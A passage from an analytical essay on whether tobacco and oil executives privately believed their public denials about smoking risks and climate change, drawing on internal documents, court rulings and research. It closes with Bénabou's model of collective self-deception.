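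Yeaman was less definite about cancer. He assumed the Surgeon General's committee would blame cigarettes for lung cancer and other harms, and he suggested that the industry challenge those charges while paying for serious research and selling better filters. His memo is strong evidence that a senior lawyer thought nicotine was addictive, but it does not show that he thought cigarettes caused cancer.

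The Surgeon General's report concluded in January 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer. The industry kept calling this an open question. The government's brief quotes a senior Philip Morris executive explaining that the aim was to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". He was thinking about how to keep customers, and did not need to believe the reassurance himself.

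In 1969 an employee of Brown and Williamson proposed a publicity campaign in similar terms. "Doubt is our product," the employee wrote, arguing that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Critics of other industries have often borrowed the phrase, including critics of Exxon over its climate research. The proposal is unsigned, so we cannot compare it with anything its writer said in public.

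The rest of the proposal is more ambiguous than its famous line. The writer conceded that the company had no information to support a claim that cigarettes were good for people, and recommended sticking to well-documented facts. Someone who believed the case against smoking was unproven could also have wanted to publicise the gaps in it. But the writer valued doubt because it helped the company, and showed little interest in whether it was justified.

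The best-known denial came on 14 April 1994, when the chief executives of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a House of Representatives committee that nicotine was not addictive. Slate's *Big Tobacco's Self-Immolation* (1998) suggests that a punitive law against the industry became almost inevitable at that point. Schwartz's *Reengineering the Cigarette* (1999) recounts that the executives mostly spoke about their own beliefs. James Johnston of R. J. Reynolds instead said that cigarettes did not meet the classic definition of addiction because they did not intoxicate people.

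The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury but charged none of them. They had sworn that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, and it is very hard to prove that someone believes what he denies believing. There is plenty of evidence that their companies knew nicotine was addictive. Yeaman had called it addictive 31 years earlier, and a 1991 research report at Reynolds included the admission that "we are basically in the nicotine business". But we would still need to know whether Johnston or any of the others had read such papers and accepted them.

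One of the seven, Thomas Sandefur of Brown and Williamson, also faced a public accusation of perjury from Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research. Muckraker Farm's *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1996), a profile of Wigand, describes a dispute between them in late 1992 over coumarin, a pipe tobacco additive that had caused tumours in rats and mice. Wigand wanted to remove it, and he says Sandefur told him that this would hurt sales. If so, Sandefur put sales ahead of a warning from his own scientist. But Wigand was in a bitter conflict with the company, and his account does not show what Sandefur thought about nicotine.

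### What the federal court found

In 1999 the US government sued the major cigarette companies under an anti-racketeering law. The trial began in 2004 and lasted nine months. Judge Gladys Kessler, who sat without a jury, heard 84 witnesses in person, read testimony from 162 and admitted nearly 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 she ruled that the companies had knowingly deceived the public for more than 50 years about the effects of smoking. Philip Morris said that neither the law nor the evidence supported the ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

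The headings of Kessler's opinion, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), show that she did not think scientists had reached a consensus before 1964. But she found that the companies had already recognised the growing evidence internally and, in the 1950s, had begun a joint campaign to deny it.

Because a company has no mind of its own, its intent depends on what particular people in it thought. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld most of Kessler's ruling. The three judges doubted that a court could establish an intention to deceive by combining what different employees knew, and looked instead at the state of mind of the officers who had made or approved the statements.

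The clearest example was Joseph Cullman III, the president of Philip Morris. In a 1971 television interview, he denied that cigarettes were dangerous to pregnant women or their babies, although Helmut Wakeham, his vice-president for research, had given him information to the contrary two years earlier. Cullman may not have believed this information, but he could not honestly have presented the matter as free of doubt.

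For most of the other executives, Kessler relied on circumstantial evidence. She thought it "absurd to believe" that such senior executives did not know their statements were false, since anyone in their jobs would be expected to know about the company's research. The housing evidence suggests caution about inferring knowledge from a person's job, since the managers closest to subprime loans did no better than others with their own homes.

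The evidence that insiders knew is stronger for tobacco than for housing, because the tobacco companies' own scientists had stated outright that smoking causes lung cancer. An executive only had to believe them, without making the kind of forecast about house prices that a mortgage trader needed to see that his bonds were dangerous.

The appeal judges held that reckless disregard for the truth was enough to prove intent, so the law might treat a wilfully blind executive much like a liar. They also held that the companies had known their statements were false. But this was a civil case, so the government only had to show that fraud was more likely than not.

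The companies had argued that their statements about causation and addiction were opinions expressed in good faith. On appeal they used the same defence for second-hand smoke, pointing out that scientists had not reached a consensus on its dangers until 1986. The judges replied that the companies' own research had shown the danger before then. In 1980, for example, a Philip Morris scientist reviewed a paper which found that other people's smoke damaged the airways of non-smokers. The scientist found "little to criticize" and warned that the paper could be very damaging to the industry.

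The companies' lawyer told the appeal judges that his clients disagreed with Kessler's findings of fact but were not challenging them. Appeal courts rarely overturn such findings, so their decision not to challenge them was not an admission. Kessler's list of fraudulent acts omits the best-known denials. She excluded six statements, all testimony to Congress, because the Constitution protects attempts to influence the government.

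### Scientists, lawyers and salespeople

The evidence of private belief is strongest for the companies' scientists. Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, told his superiors in 1962 that the evidence against cigarettes was overwhelming and the evidence on the other side was scant. William Farone, who worked at Philip Morris for 18 years from 1976, testified that he had never talked with a scientist at the company who said that smoking did not cause disease. Kessler found him an impressive and credible witness.

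Farone also said that executives never disputed the science when he discussed it with them, and talked only about how the company should respond. He thought his own job proved that they accepted the science, because Philip Morris had hired him partly to help develop a less hazardous cigarette. But a company might also want such a product to reassure worried customers, so the hiring is weaker evidence than what Farone heard in conversation. He was a former employee testifying for the government, and he could describe only Philip Morris, and only from 1976 onwards.

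On some questions the industry's scientists knew more than scientists outside it. Smokers who switch to a "light" cigarette tend to draw on it harder or more often to get their usual dose of nicotine, which researchers call compensation. A 1978 BAT memo said that most habitual smokers did this. Farone testified that colleagues at Philip Morris, including his supervisors, tried to stop the company from publicly acknowledging it. They would have had less reason to hide the finding if they had doubted it.

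It is harder to tell what the lawyers believed. In a passage quoted by Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, Kessler described them as central to the fraud, saying they told scientists what research to do and not to do, and checked scientific papers as well as press releases. A trade survey of industry opinion, reproduced in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025), describes attorneys as the final censor of what the industry did about health.

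But a lawyer's memo usually concerns what an opponent could prove and how an admission would hurt the client. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris's documents, quotes a memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, which called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have". The companies could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. A lawyer could have given that advice whether or not he believed nicotine was addictive. Yeaman's memo is unusual because he stated a fact about the drug as well as a legal risk.

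The public relations staff came closer to a confession. William Kloepfer, the Tobacco Institute's head of public relations, wrote to its president, Earle Clements, that their basic position was open to the charge of "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes", and that somebody might formally find them guilty of it. Kloepfer plainly saw the danger, though he did not quite write that the charge was true. After reading the letter, Clements must have known of the danger too.

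Very little evidence survives about salespeople, and some of it suggests sincere belief. In the trade survey, one distributor complained that the public believed "wild statistical claims" by the Public Health Service and the American Cancer Society. He may well have meant it. Distributors did not see the companies' laboratory reports, so he was hardly an insider on cancer, and his income gave him a reason to prefer the industry's account. *Tobacco or Healthy Children*, an article by critics of the industry, suggests that many tobacco workers are decent people with a blind spot, who see their employer as a thriving business under attack from fringe scientists. That is plausible, but it is the critics' impression and is not based on a survey of employees.

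### Whether the executives smoked

Tobacco executives' own smoking is the closest equivalent to securitization managers' purchases of second homes as evidence of what insiders believed. An executive who thought smoking was deadly had strong reason to stop and to keep his children from starting.

Smoking is a much worse test of belief than buying a house. An executive who knew the danger might have kept smoking because he was unable to quit or worried about how quitting would look to his colleagues. One who did not smoke might just have disliked it. To learn much, researchers would need smoking rates for tobacco executives and for a control group, such as food company executives of the same age and income. They would also need to know who quit after 1964. British doctors, who had read the evidence and did not profit from cigarettes, quit faster than the rest of the public. Nobody seems to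 have published comparable figures for the tobacco industry.

The evidence on whether industry insiders smoked is anecdotal, and the anecdotes conflict. David Goerlitz, a model in Winston cigarette advertisements who later campaigned against smoking, recalled asking R. J. Reynolds executives why they did not smoke. He said one of them answered that they left it to the young, the poor, the black and the stupid. But Geoffrey Bible, who became chief executive of Philip Morris in 1994, was a smoker. So was Victor Crawford, a Tobacco Institute lobbyist who developed throat cancer and then publicly admitted that he had lied for the industry. Crawford smoked cigarettes and, by his own account, did not believe what he said about them, so whether insiders smoked is weak evidence of what they believed.

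### How they justified the work

In March 1994, a few weeks before the congressional hearing, the New York Times Magazine published an article on how tobacco executives lived with themselves. According to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists, the executives rejected the accusation that they were responsible for smokers' deaths. They argued that their product was legal and that the same government that put health warnings on the packets also subsidised tobacco farmers. They ridiculed people who accused them of pushing a drug, and described their work as promoting freedom of choice.

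These arguments can be made even if cigarettes are dangerous. An executive could accept that smoking killed people and still think they had a right to smoke, as someone in the alcohol or motorcycle business might think about their own product. This may be how some insiders knew about the danger and kept a fairly clear conscience. It would also explain why they could discuss cancer calmly in an interview yet fight so hard against the claim that nicotine was addictive, since an addicted customer is not choosing freely. Believing that nicotine was not addictive was useful to them in court and probably comforting, which makes it a good candidate for a motivated belief.

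Philip Morris's later conduct suggests that at least its official position depended on its interests. In October 1997, after heavy losses in court, the company conceded to a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". It still insisted that a proper definition must include intoxication, much as Johnston had argued in 1994. The next year it joined a settlement in which the industry agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, and the company's leaders then came to see advantages in admitting addiction. No discovery about nicotine explains the timing. But a company's lawyers can change what it says without its executives changing their minds, and we do not know how many of them had agreed with the old position.

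### Could they have honestly doubted it?

In 1954 a tobacco executive could have found respectable reasons to doubt that smoking caused lung cancer. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, argued later in the decade that a common genetic cause might lead some people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Tobacco manufacturers paid Fisher as a consultant, but Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, also distrusted the studies. A company president with no scientific training could sincerely have preferred their opinion, especially as his income, friendships and self-respect depended on it. Kessler's finding that there was no consensus before 1964 supports this defence of the men who signed the Frank Statement.

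Sincere doubt becomes much less plausible after 1964. A doubter then had to reject the Surgeon General's conclusion and, at companies such as Philip Morris, the opinion of his company's own scientists. He could do so by demanding proof that studies of smokers could never provide, such as a complete account of how smoke turns a healthy cell into a cancer. If he raised his standard of proof each time the evidence improved, he might have kept doubting without ever having to lie to himself.

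The way the companies ran their research is evidence that they did not sincerely doubt the link between smoking and lung cancer. People who believe their product is safe should want independent scientists to confirm it. According to the government's brief, the companies instead paid for projects that their lawyers directed and designed to produce favourable results, then cited those results as if they were independent. A note at BAT described the aim of one international industry group as "throwing up a smoke screen". A company that believed its product was safe might also fear that a plaintiff could use a misleading result in court, but that fear does not explain why the companies hid who had paid for the work.

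This arrangement could deceive executives as well as the public. If lawyers decided which studies went ahead and which reports circulated, a chief executive could spend years reading only reassuring science. We cannot tell from the companies' files how many executives were in that position, because those who never asked whether smoking was harmful would have left no memos about it. But not everyone at the top was shielded in this way. In 1977 Alexander Holtzman, a lawyer at Philip Morris, warned Cullman that a project had concluded that cigarette smoke causes emphysema. The tobacco companies had jointly paid for the project, so Cullman could not dismiss the finding as the work of the industry's enemies.

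## The case that insiders knew: oil companies and global warming

Like the tobacco companies, the big American oil companies told the public that the science was unsettled while their own scientists mostly accepted it. But Exxon's scientists published much of their research in academic journals, so in 1985 an outsider with access to a good library could have read much the same forecasts as an Exxon manager. Exxon's internal files are therefore most useful for showing who at the company received those forecasts and whether they accepted them.

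The argument is mainly about Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999 to form ExxonMobil. In 2015 journalists published internal documents in which Exxon scientists had warned executives about global warming since at least 1977. ExxonMobil replied that it had studied the subject openly for nearly 40 years, and challenged the public to read the documents. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, who both worked in Harvard's history of science department, did so.

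### Exxon's forecasts and the warming that followed

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the company's forecasts with what happened later. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications for every forecast that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels behind them. They found 16, in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of these forecasts with models they built or ran, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

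The researchers first checked whether each forecast was consistent with the observed warming, given the uncertainty in both. Ten of the 16 were, or 63 per cent. Twelve were consistent after the researchers adjusted for the difference between the build-up of greenhouse gases that the forecasters had assumed and the actual build-up. Some graphs contained separate forecasts for high and low emissions. When the researchers counted each graph or table only once, without the adjustment, 10 of 12 were consistent, or 83 per cent, the highest figure they report.

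A vague forecast passes this test more easily than a precise one, so the researchers also gave each forecast a skill score, which measures how much better it did than simply predicting no change:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of predicting no change)

A 1982 Exxon briefing on the greenhouse effect, marked for company use only and circulated widely among managers, included a graph that forecast global warming. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and one that does worse than predicting no change scores below zero. The graph scored 82 per cent, so its error was 18 per cent of the error from predicting no change. The world warmed by roughly 0.7 °C between 1982 and 2019, which puts the graph's error at about 0.13 °C. Exxon's earliest forecast, from 1977, scored below zero because it predicted far too much warming.

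The score of 82 per cent somewhat overstates the accuracy of the 1982 graph. The score falls to 37 per cent after the adjustment for greenhouse gases, so the graph probably did well partly because its errors cancelled each other out. The graph also narrowly failed the consistency test.

On average, though, the forecasts were about as accurate as those of academic and government scientists. The 16 had a mean skill score of 67 per cent, and those from the company's own models averaged 72 per cent. Eighteen academic and government forecasts from 1970 to 2007 averaged 69 per cent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent. Exxon's scientists expected an average of 0.20 °C of warming per decade, and the academic and government scientists expected 0.19 °C.

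Nobody could have known in 1982 that the forecasts were right, so these scores do not show that Exxon's managers knew it. The confidence of Exxon's scientists at the time is a better guide to what the managers could have believed. The uncertainty in the scientists' forecasts was about 21 per cent in either direction, compared with 16 per cent for independent scientists, and Exxon's scientists never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen.

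In 11 documents from 1979 to 1985, they also estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation. The middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, announced that scientists had detected a human influence. A manager who had sensibly withheld judgment in 1982 until the evidence came in therefore had an answer by the late 1990s, when the companies were advertising their doubts most heavily.

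### What the advertisements told the public

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials" that Mobil and later ExxonMobil ran on the New York Times opinion page between 1989 and 2004. These were paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles.

The researchers labelled passages in each document as acknowledging or doubting that global warming was real and human-caused, then gave the document an overall position. One researcher labelled every document. The other labelled a random sample of 36, and the two agreed on the overall position 89 per cent of the time. They treated doubt that the world was warming as reasonable until 1990, and doubt that humans were responsible as reasonable until 1995, because the IPCC first reached those conclusions in those years.

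| Type of document | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Internal documents | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| New York Times advertorials | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81 per cent) expressed doubt. In 1997, shortly before governments met in Kyoto to agree limits on emissions, Mobil told readers that "we still don't know" what part human emissions might play in global warming. A 2000 ExxonMobil advertorial, headed "Unsettled Science", used a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist whose data it used, called this "very misleading", because one patch of ocean does not represent the whole planet. Meanwhile ExxonMobil's main climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi,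 was helping to write the 2001 IPCC report, which attributed most of the warming of the previous 50 years to human activities.

The figure for internal documents depends heavily on how the researchers treated reasonable doubt. When they made no allowance for it, only 3 of 18 internal documents simply acknowledged human-caused warming, while 11 were mixed and 4 expressed doubt. The 1982 briefing, for example, was mixed. It estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.3 to 3.1 °C, but also stated that there was no unambiguous evidence that warming had begun. Like most climate scientists at the time, Exxon's scientists expected warming but were unsure whether it had started. Supran and Oreskes accept the company's claim that its researchers "mirrored global understanding", but object that the advertorials conveyed only the doubts.

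### Exxon's objections to the study

ExxonMobil rejected the study at once. A spokesman called it "inaccurate and preposterous" and said the company's statements had been consistent with its understanding of the science, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Study says ExxonMobil misled public about dangers of climate change*. The company also claimed that the researchers had withdrawn an earlier allegation that it hid its research. Oreskes and Supran (2017) reply in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* that they never made that allegation.

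In 2020 Vijay Swarup, the company's vice-president for research and development, published a fuller criticism in the journal that had carried the study. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* summarises his case. His best point was that the researchers had compared Mobil's advertorials with Exxon's internal documents, although the two were separate companies until 1999. A Mobil advertisement that contradicted a private Exxon memo does not show that Mobil was hiding what it knew. A critic quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation counted 25 advertorials from before the merger and 11 from after it.

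*Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) presents evidence of what Mobil itself knew. An internal Mobil report from 1983 noted considerable scientific uncertainty, but warned that warming could raise sea levels by 15 to 20 feet and that public concern could lead to "restrictions on fossil fuel". A 1995 primer on climate science, which Mobil co-wrote for an industry group called the Global Climate Coalition, is more damaging because it rejected the contrarian arguments then in circulation as unconvincing. Mobil published its "We still don't know" advertisement two years later.

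Swarup also complained that Supran and Oreskes had examined less than 3 per cent of the advertorials, taken from a collection that the campaign group Greenpeace had compiled. Most of the rest were about other subjects, but they had missed some relevant ones. In an addendum, Supran and Oreskes checked 1,448 advertisements and found 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused. Of those, 28 (72 per cent) expressed doubt, which is somewhat below the original 81 per cent but still supports the original conclusion.

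Kimberly Neuendorf, an academic whom ExxonMobil paid to review the study, raised another objection. Legal Newsline quotes her complaint that the people who labelled the documents should not have known what the study was trying to find, but were "the investigators themselves". Her being paid by ExxonMobil is a reason to check this criticism, not to ignore it, and it is fair. The high rate of agreement between the two researchers does not answer it, since both had criticised the company before. But biased labelling is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 83 and 12 per cent, and the researchers published supporting quotations for every document, so readers can check the labelling.

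### Designing for higher seas and thawing ground

Oil platforms and pipelines have to last for decades, so a company that wrongly ignores climate change when designing them risks its own money. These design decisions are the industry's closest equivalent to the securitization managers' house purchases.

*What Exxon knew about the Earth's melting Arctic* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) describes the work of Ken Croasdale, an ice researcher at Imperial Oil, Exxon's Canadian subsidiary. Between 1986 and 1992, his team used outside climate models, including one from NASA, to study how warming would affect the company's Arctic business. They expected the Beaufort Sea to be free of ice for more of the year, which would make exploration cheaper. They also expected higher waves, which could damage offshore structures, and thawing permafrost, which could damage buildings and pipelines on land. *New Documents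 Expose Exxon’s Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence* (Regunberg, 2026) reports on a 1992 paper in which Exxon also considered how melting Arctic ice could affect its profits.

Designing for rising seas commits a company to more than a study does, because it adds to the cost of construction. In 1989 Shell was planning to build a North Sea gas platform higher than usual to allow for rising seas. In 1996 engineers on a gas project off Nova Scotia owned jointly by Mobil, Shell and Imperial Oil allowed for half a metre of sea-level rise due to global warming over the project's 25-year life. The Los Angeles Times, which reported the specification, pointed out that a year later Mobil was telling newspaper readers that the science was too uncertain to act on.

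Raising the platforms may have been ordinary prudence. Engineers routinely design for storms they do not expect to see. Suppose raising a platform costs $10 million and a flooded platform would cost $1 billion. The extra height is worth buying if it has more than a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a flood. An engineer who was certain the seas would rise would buy it, but so might one who thought global warming was probably a false alarm.

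The Nova Scotia figure looks more like a safety margin than a forecast. Half a metre in 25 years is 2 centimetres a year, at least four times as fast as the sea has risen in recent decades. In 1995 the IPCC's central estimate was about half a metre by 2100. The specification therefore shows only that Mobil's engineers thought the risk was large enough to pay for, not that they expected such a rise.

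Even so, the designs are awkward for the companies, because they were advising the public to treat the same uncertainty differently. In a 1998 publication that Supran and Oreskes quote, the industry argued that the world should not buy an "insurance policy" against global warming while the science remained so uncertain. Engineers off Nova Scotia had already designed a taller platform as a precaution against it. An executive could defend both decisions by arguing that a taller platform was cheap and the Kyoto agreement was expensive. But an executive who knew about the designs could not honestly have thought that the risk was too remote to plan for.

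The designs are better evidence of what engineers believed than of what chief executives believed, since they rarely choose the height of a platform. Chief executives' private investments would also be weak evidence of their views on warming. An executive who kept his Exxon shares may have doubted that the world was warming, or he may have accepted that it was but doubted that governments would act to reduce demand for oil.

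### What Lee Raymond may have believed

Exxon's climate scientists almost certainly believed their own findings. In a 1982 memo they described their results as "in accord with the scientific consensus", and in 1985 the head of their modelling work told colleagues that the work was "state of the art". They also published similar conclusions in academic journals, where other scientists could challenge them.

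Lee Raymond, who ran Exxon from 1993 and then ExxonMobil until the end of 2005, took a different view in public. In 1997 he questioned whether the Earth was really warming. In 1999 he said climate projections came from "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In a 2005 television interview he suggested that sunspots and the wobble of the Earth might be changing the climate, and said many scientists disagreed with the IPCC.

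Raymond may well have meant it. He had a doctorate in chemical engineering and was used to judging technical arguments for himself. The journalist Steve Coll, in *Private Empire* (2012), a history of ExxonMobil, portrays him as a convinced sceptic. He took much the same line for eight years, including in an interview, where he could not just read out a text that lawyers had approved. Some others at the company expressed similar doubts in private. In one internal document from 2002, the writer complained of the IPCC's "all-too-apparent bias" towards playing down uncertainty. We would not expect to find such a complaint in the company's files if everyone there had privately accepted the science.

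A change in the advertisements is weaker evidence that Raymond's own opinion mattered. Supran and Oreskes found 15 advertisements from 2005 onwards that acknowledged human-caused warming, though all but one did so only by implication. ExxonMobil still sold oil after Raymond left, so it still had a commercial interest in doubt. But public opinion and the political climate were changing too, and three advertorials from 2007 still expressed doubt. Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, also kept criticising climate models. In 2015 he said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. Exxon's 1982 graph implied that the world would be 1.3 °C warmer at 600 parts per million than at 450.

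The case against Raymond's sincerity is that he had ample opportunity to learn better. In 1997 he mocked "prophets of doom" for supposedly predicting in the 1970s that an ice age was coming. Only about 14 per cent of the relevant scientific papers from 1965 to 1977 had predicted cooling, and in 1977 the Exxon scientist James Black had told the company's management committee that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Raymond may never have seen Black's presentation, but as chief executive he could have asked Kheshgi or another of the company's climate scientists. He would also have known that doubt was useful. According to a 1988 memo, Exxon's strategy was already to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science.

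Raymond's doubts were probably real, but he seems to have held climate science to a higher standard than other uncertain knowledge. Oil companies spend billions of dollars on wells on the basis of imperfect models of the rock below, without waiting for proof that the oil is there. If Raymond demanded proof only when the conclusion threatened his business, his scepticism was a motivated belief. A memo could prove knowing denial only if it showed him privately accepting the forecasts he disparaged in public, and none of the best-known documents does.

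The slogan "Exxon knew" obscures this distinction. It reasonably summarizes what the company's scientists had found and reported to managers by the early 1980s. But a manager can receive a report without reading or believing it, and many of the managers who received the 1982 briefing had no part in the advertisements of the late 1990s. In the federal tobacco case, the appeal judges avoided a similar mistake by asking what particular officers thought when they made or approved a statement.

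Supran and Oreskes can be right that the companies misled the public even if Raymond believed what he said and thought his own scientists were wrong. Readers of the "Unsettled Science" advertisement would still have learned nothing about what ExxonMobil's experts had concluded, and many would have assumed that those experts shared the company's doubts.

### The lawsuits

The best-known judgment so far went in ExxonMobil's favour, but it was about accounting. New York's attorney general began investigating the company in 2015 and sued it in 2018 under the Martin Act, a state law against securities fraud. The state argued that ExxonMobil had deceived investors about how it prepared for future climate regulation. The company told them it assumed a cost of up to $80 per ton of carbon dioxide in wealthy countries by 2040 but, according to the state, often used lower figures when planning its own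 projects.

In December 2019, after a trial without a jury, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had not proved that ExxonMobil misled reasonable investors. The state lost even though the Martin Act does not require proof of intent to deceive. It had dropped its claim of common-law fraud, which does require such proof, at the end of the trial. Ostrager did not decide what ExxonMobil's executives believed or whether the company had misled the public about climate science. He called the lawsuit "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and wrote that he was not absolving the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change.

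Dozens of cities, counties and states have brought a different kind of case, accusing oil companies of deceiving the public and asking them to pay for damage from climate change. None had reached trial by August 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Boulder, Colorado, and Big Oil Prepare for High-Stakes Clash in Supreme Court*. The city and county of Boulder sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018. The US Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to review a Colorado ruling in the case, Howe reported in *Supreme Court agrees to hear case on Colorado dispute over climate change*.

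The justices heard arguments on 5 October and have yet to rule. The main question is whether federal law rules out state-law claims for harm from greenhouse gases that cross state and national borders (quoted in Ballotpedia, *Suncor Energy Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*). The court will also consider whether it has the power to hear the case at this stage. Some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments, according to *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026). The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). The justices do not need to decide what any executive believed, and a broad victory for the companies could prevent juries from considering it.

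Some of the other cases are moving forward for now. Multnomah County (2026), in Oregon, announced that on 2 November a judge had rejected all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss its lawsuit against ExxonMobil and other companies and trade groups. The county is seeking more than $51 billion, and one of its claims is for fraud. At this stage a judge generally assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would be enough to win, so the decision is not a finding that anyone lied.

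The Massachusetts case against ExxonMobil may reveal more about individual executives. Kusnetz (2026), in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*, reports that the state attorney general's court filings include previously undisclosed documents about the company's internal deliberations. The scientists' forecasts can't establish whether any executive believed them, but such records could if they show a named executive accepting a forecast and then approving an advertisement that cast doubt on it.

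## The case that rewards shape belief: a model and three studies

Lee Raymond may have believed what he said about climate models, but he might have thought otherwise if he had not run an oil company. The same could be true of the managers who bought second homes in 2005. On this view, insiders said what they believed about the risks, but their rewards had biased how they weighed the evidence.

The records from housing, tobacco and oil are a poor test of whether rewards shape belief, because people with different rewards in those industries also differed in many other ways. Economists have run experiments that assigned rewards at random, one with loan officers in India and another with competitive debaters. Others have followed Canadian financial advisers into and out of their jobs. Bénabou's model offers an explanation of why someone would fool himself when a false belief can cost him money,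 and why a whole firm would do so at once.

### How a group can deny bad news

Bénabou imagines a group of people with a stake in the same project, such as the staff of a bank that has bet heavily on mortgages. The model has four steps.

1. Everyone receives the same news about the project, which is either good or bad.
2. Each person accepts the news or looks away from it (wilful blindness), which need not be a conscious choice.
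3. Each person decides whether to put more work into the project, given what he now believes. While he waits for the outcome, he enjoys the prospect of success or dreads failure.
4. The project succeeds or fails, and everyone receives a payoff.

Everyone in the model sees the same news, so nobody has a reason to copy a colleague who seems to know more. This makes the model different from theories of herding, in which sensible people follow others because they might be better informed.

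The payoff in the last step is

U₂ⁱ = θ[αeⁱ + (1 − α)e⁻ⁱ].

Here U₂ⁱ is the payoff person i can expect, and θ is the value of the project, which is higher after good news than after bad. His choice eⁱ is 1 if he puts in more work and 0 if he stops, and e⁻ⁱ is the average of his colleagues' choices. The weight of his own choice in his payoff is α. If α is 1, only his own work counts toward his payoff. If α is 0.2, four fifths of his payoff depends on what his colleagues do.

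A person who looks away from bad news feels better while he waits, because he expects a good outcome. But he also keeps working on a project he should have abandoned. He is more likely to look away if he cares a lot about hope and dread, or if the mistake would do him little harm.

He can only deceive himself so far, though. If he knows that he tends to forget bad news, he will not fully trust his own optimism.

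### When denial spreads

Suppose a mortgage desk's project is worth 10 if the housing market is sound and −10 if it is not, and the news is good 80 per cent of the time. A trader's own deals account for a fifth of his payoff and his colleagues' deals for the rest. Making more deals takes effort, which he counts as a loss of 1. While he waits for the outcome, each point of payoff he expects gives him as much pleasure as a quarter of a point of real payoff. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that ignoring bad news carries no direct penalty and that he values later payoffs as much as earlier ones.

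These numbers are not Bénabou's, but they satisfy the conditions of his model. The table shows a trader's position after bad news.

| After bad news | Colleagues accept it and stop | Colleagues look away and carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff he expects if he accepts the news | 0 | −8 |
| Payoff he expects if he looks away | 10 | 6 |
| Improvement in his expectations | 10 | 14 |
| What that comfort is worth to him (a quarter) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
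| What looking away costs him | 3 | 3 |

In both columns, the trader who looks away spends 1 on effort and loses 2, a fifth of 10, on his own bad deals.

The comfort of looking away depends on what his colleagues do. If they have stopped, accepting the news means expecting to gain nothing. Looking away is then worth 2.5 and costs 3, so he accepts the news. If they are carrying on, accepting the news means expecting to lose 8 because of them. In an office where everyone forgets bad news, a trader who remembers good news can be only 80 per cent sure that the market is sound, so he expects 6 rather than 10. Even so, looking away is now worth 3.5 and still costs 3, so he looks away too.

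An office of the same traders with the same pay can therefore be either realistic or deluded, and both states are stable. Bénabou calls the mechanism "Mutually Assured Delusion".

When colleagues' optimism is helpful, their denial gives a trader less reason to deny bad news himself. Suppose the project is still worth 2 after bad news, which is too little to justify his own effort but better than nothing. If his colleagues carry on, he can accept the news and still expect 1.6 from their work, which makes the truth easier to bear. Bénabou's example is a bank whose staff make ordinary mortgages, which usually stay profitable in a mild recession. He contrasts it with firms such as Lehman Brothers and Citigroup, whose strategies could be either extremely profitable or disastrous.

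The model therefore predicts collective denial mostly in businesses with a new and complicated product that usually makes money but occasionally ruins everyone. Denial is also more likely where people cannot easily leave because their savings, skills or reputations are tied to the firm. Staff at the energy company Enron held on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in its shares, and most never sold, although they could have at nearly any time. This fits the model, but they may instead have neglected their pensions, as many people do without deluding themselves.

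Worse news can make a person more realistic, because it makes his own mistakes more harmful. But if his fate depends mainly on his colleagues, it also makes the truth more frightening, and Bénabou shows that a group that accepted moderately bad news may then deny news that is worse.

### Why staff take their view from leaders

In most firms some people's mistakes matter more than others'. Workers may lose their jobs if a manager invests too much in a doomed project, but the manager loses little if the workers put too much effort into it. Workers therefore have much more reason to ignore bad news when the manager ignores it, while their attitude hardly affects the manager.

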